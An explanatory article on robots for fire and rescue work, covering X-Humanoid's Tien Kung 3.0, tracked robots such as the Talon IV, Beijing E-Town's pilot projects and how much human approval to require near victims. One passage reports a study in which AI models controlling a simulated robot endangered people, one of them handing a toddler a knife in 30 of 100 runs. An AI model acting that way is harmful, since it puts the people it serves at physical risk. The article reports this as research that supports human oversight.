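Such figures go out of date quickly. In August 2026, the best system could do 25% of the tasks on five robot-control benchmarks with a success rate of 80% or more, up from 17% a year earlier. By November that share was 43%, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Better control software could soon improve a robot's dexterity and judgement, but waterproofing its motors requires changes to the hardware.

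### The robots in use now

Bomb squads, police tactical teams and urban search and rescue teams already use ground robots. According to an article on the ASTM tests in SDM, a security trade magazine, these range from devices small enough to throw to roughly 500-kilogram machines with robotic arms. Many of the models in NIST's results run on tracks, including the 58-kilogram Talon IV.

At the Notre-Dame fire in April 2019, the Paris fire brigade sent a tracked robot called Colossus into the cathedral to spray water where the roof might fall on firefighters. After a parking garage collapsed in Manhattan in April 2023, New York's fire department sent in Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, Spot, and also used drones. Drones can fly over rubble and look through upper windows, but they have short flight times and cannot clear a passage.

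#### Does a rescue robot need a human shape?

The argument for a human shape is that buildings and rescue tools are made for people. A humanoid could in principle climb stairs, move through doors and corridors, reach valves and switches, and use rescuers' tools without special equipment. It could also do several different jobs in one trip. Tien Kung 3.0's claimed ability to clear one-metre obstacles would also help where small tracked robots get stuck.

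But these advantages mostly depend on the hands, which the April run is not known to have tested. AgiBot's firefighting humanoid needed a hook on its wrist to carry the extinguisher, and if a robot needs special attachments anyway, one with a different kind of body could carry them too.

Walking on two legs also has disadvantages on rubble. A humanoid of Tien Kung 3.0's weight standing on one foot exerts about 24 kilopascals on the ground. The Talon IV exerts about 5 kilopascals if each of its two tracks touches an area of 60 by 10 centimetres. Real rubble touches a foot or track at only a few points, but the tracked robot still spreads its weight better and is less likely to tip a slab. The tracked robot also stays upright if its battery or software fails, whereas a humanoid collapses.

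There are designs in between. A quadruped with an arm can open some doors, and a human-like upper body on four legs would keep both hands and be less likely to fall. X-Humanoid also makes a robot with two arms on a wheeled base, which it advertises in *Tian Yi 2.0* for inspection and operation work. Wheels suit a chemical plant with level floors but not one that has collapsed.

Humanoid robots make the most sense where a building is still standing but people cannot safely enter, as at Fukushima. In rubble, there may be no doors left to open, and the best robot is probably smaller, lower to the ground or able to fly.

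### X-Humanoid's plans and Beijing E-Town's pilots

X-Humanoid wrote in April that its breakthrough provides "mature, transferable solutions" for manufacturing, logistics and commercial services. For emergency response and hazardous work, it claimed only that the breakthrough extends the use of its systems into those fields.

Factory work gives some support for the word "mature". BriefGlance's *China's Robotics Leap* reports that Tien Kung 2.0 already works on an unmanned production line. But a factory can keep its floor clear, send a technician when the robot stops and repeat the same job every day. None of that is possible in a burning building, so success in a factory would only partly carry over to rescue work.

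X-Humanoid also plans to use Tien Kung 3.0 for maintenance in difficult environments, but Gasgoo named no customer, site or kind of hazard. The Beijing Municipal Government described the robot crossing obstacles in simulated industrial environments at its launch. Neither account is evidence that the robot has done hazardous work.

Before the October edition, 北京青年报 reported that Beijing E-Town gives good teams and products from the Robot Warrior Challenge priority for pilot projects in emergency rescue, site security and city inspection. The district also puts teams in touch with emergency services, investors and suppliers. Because the contest is open to remote-controlled robots, the robots in a pilot project would not have to be autonomous. Pilots are more likely to start with security patrols and inspections, where a failure usually causes delays rather than deaths.

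The Chinese government is also pushing to deploy robots. In June 2026, its industry ministry and the regulator of state-owned companies launched a programme to test humanoids and other AI-controlled robots in real settings, Ma and Zhang reported. The programme aims to reach more than 100 valuable uses and 10,000 robots by the end of the year. Chen told them that wide adoption will still depend on safety certification and clear rules about who is liable when a robot causes harm.

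Pilot programs would be most useful if the emergency services recorded every attempt, including those in which a person had to step in. After 59 inspections in a row without a fault, they could be fairly confident of a success rate above 95% for that kind of inspection, but they would still know little about rescues.

### Who should decide near a victim?

NIST defines a response robot as an extension of its operator, who controls it from a safe distance. X-Humanoid aims for a robot that needs no operator. Both approaches are reasonable, because different parts of a rescue need different amounts of human control.

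Robots have to balance automatically, as they did in the DARPA finals. Software is also well suited to finding a way through an empty corridor, particularly when the link to the operator is poor. If robots can do this alone, one operator can supervise several and search a building faster.

Moving debris near a trapped person is different, because a mistake may be impossible to undo. If a robot has to remove 30 pieces and chooses a dangerous move 1% of the time, it has a 26% chance of making at least one dangerous move. If an operator checks each move and catches nine out of ten of the dangerous ones, the chance falls to 3%. At 20 seconds each, the checks take ten minutes, which is a long time for someone who is bleeding but usually worth it if moving the wrong piece could bring down a ceiling.

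The 1% is only an assumption, but recent tests suggest that software can make serious mistakes around people. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always acted safely when given the situations as text, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling a simulated robot. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

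The researchers designed these situations to expose failures, so the failure rates do not apply to ordinary use, and Tien Kung 3.0 runs different software. The cause of the failures is still relevant, because a robot can follow a rule against hurting people only if it recognises that a person is there. A victim covered in dust is much harder to recognise than a toddler in a kitchen.

Human operators also make mistakes. Their errors caused many of the falls in the 2015 DARPA finals, and a tired operator looking at a delayed picture may approve a bad move. An operator's check helps most when the robot stops first, sends a clear image and waits.

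It would be sensible to let the robot walk and search alone, but require a person's approval before it touches a victim or moves anything that might be supporting a load. This is harder if the robot finds someone after it has lost contact with the rescuers. In most cases it should go back along its route until it regains contact, report the location and let the rescuers decide, because nobody would know about the victim if it stayed and waited.
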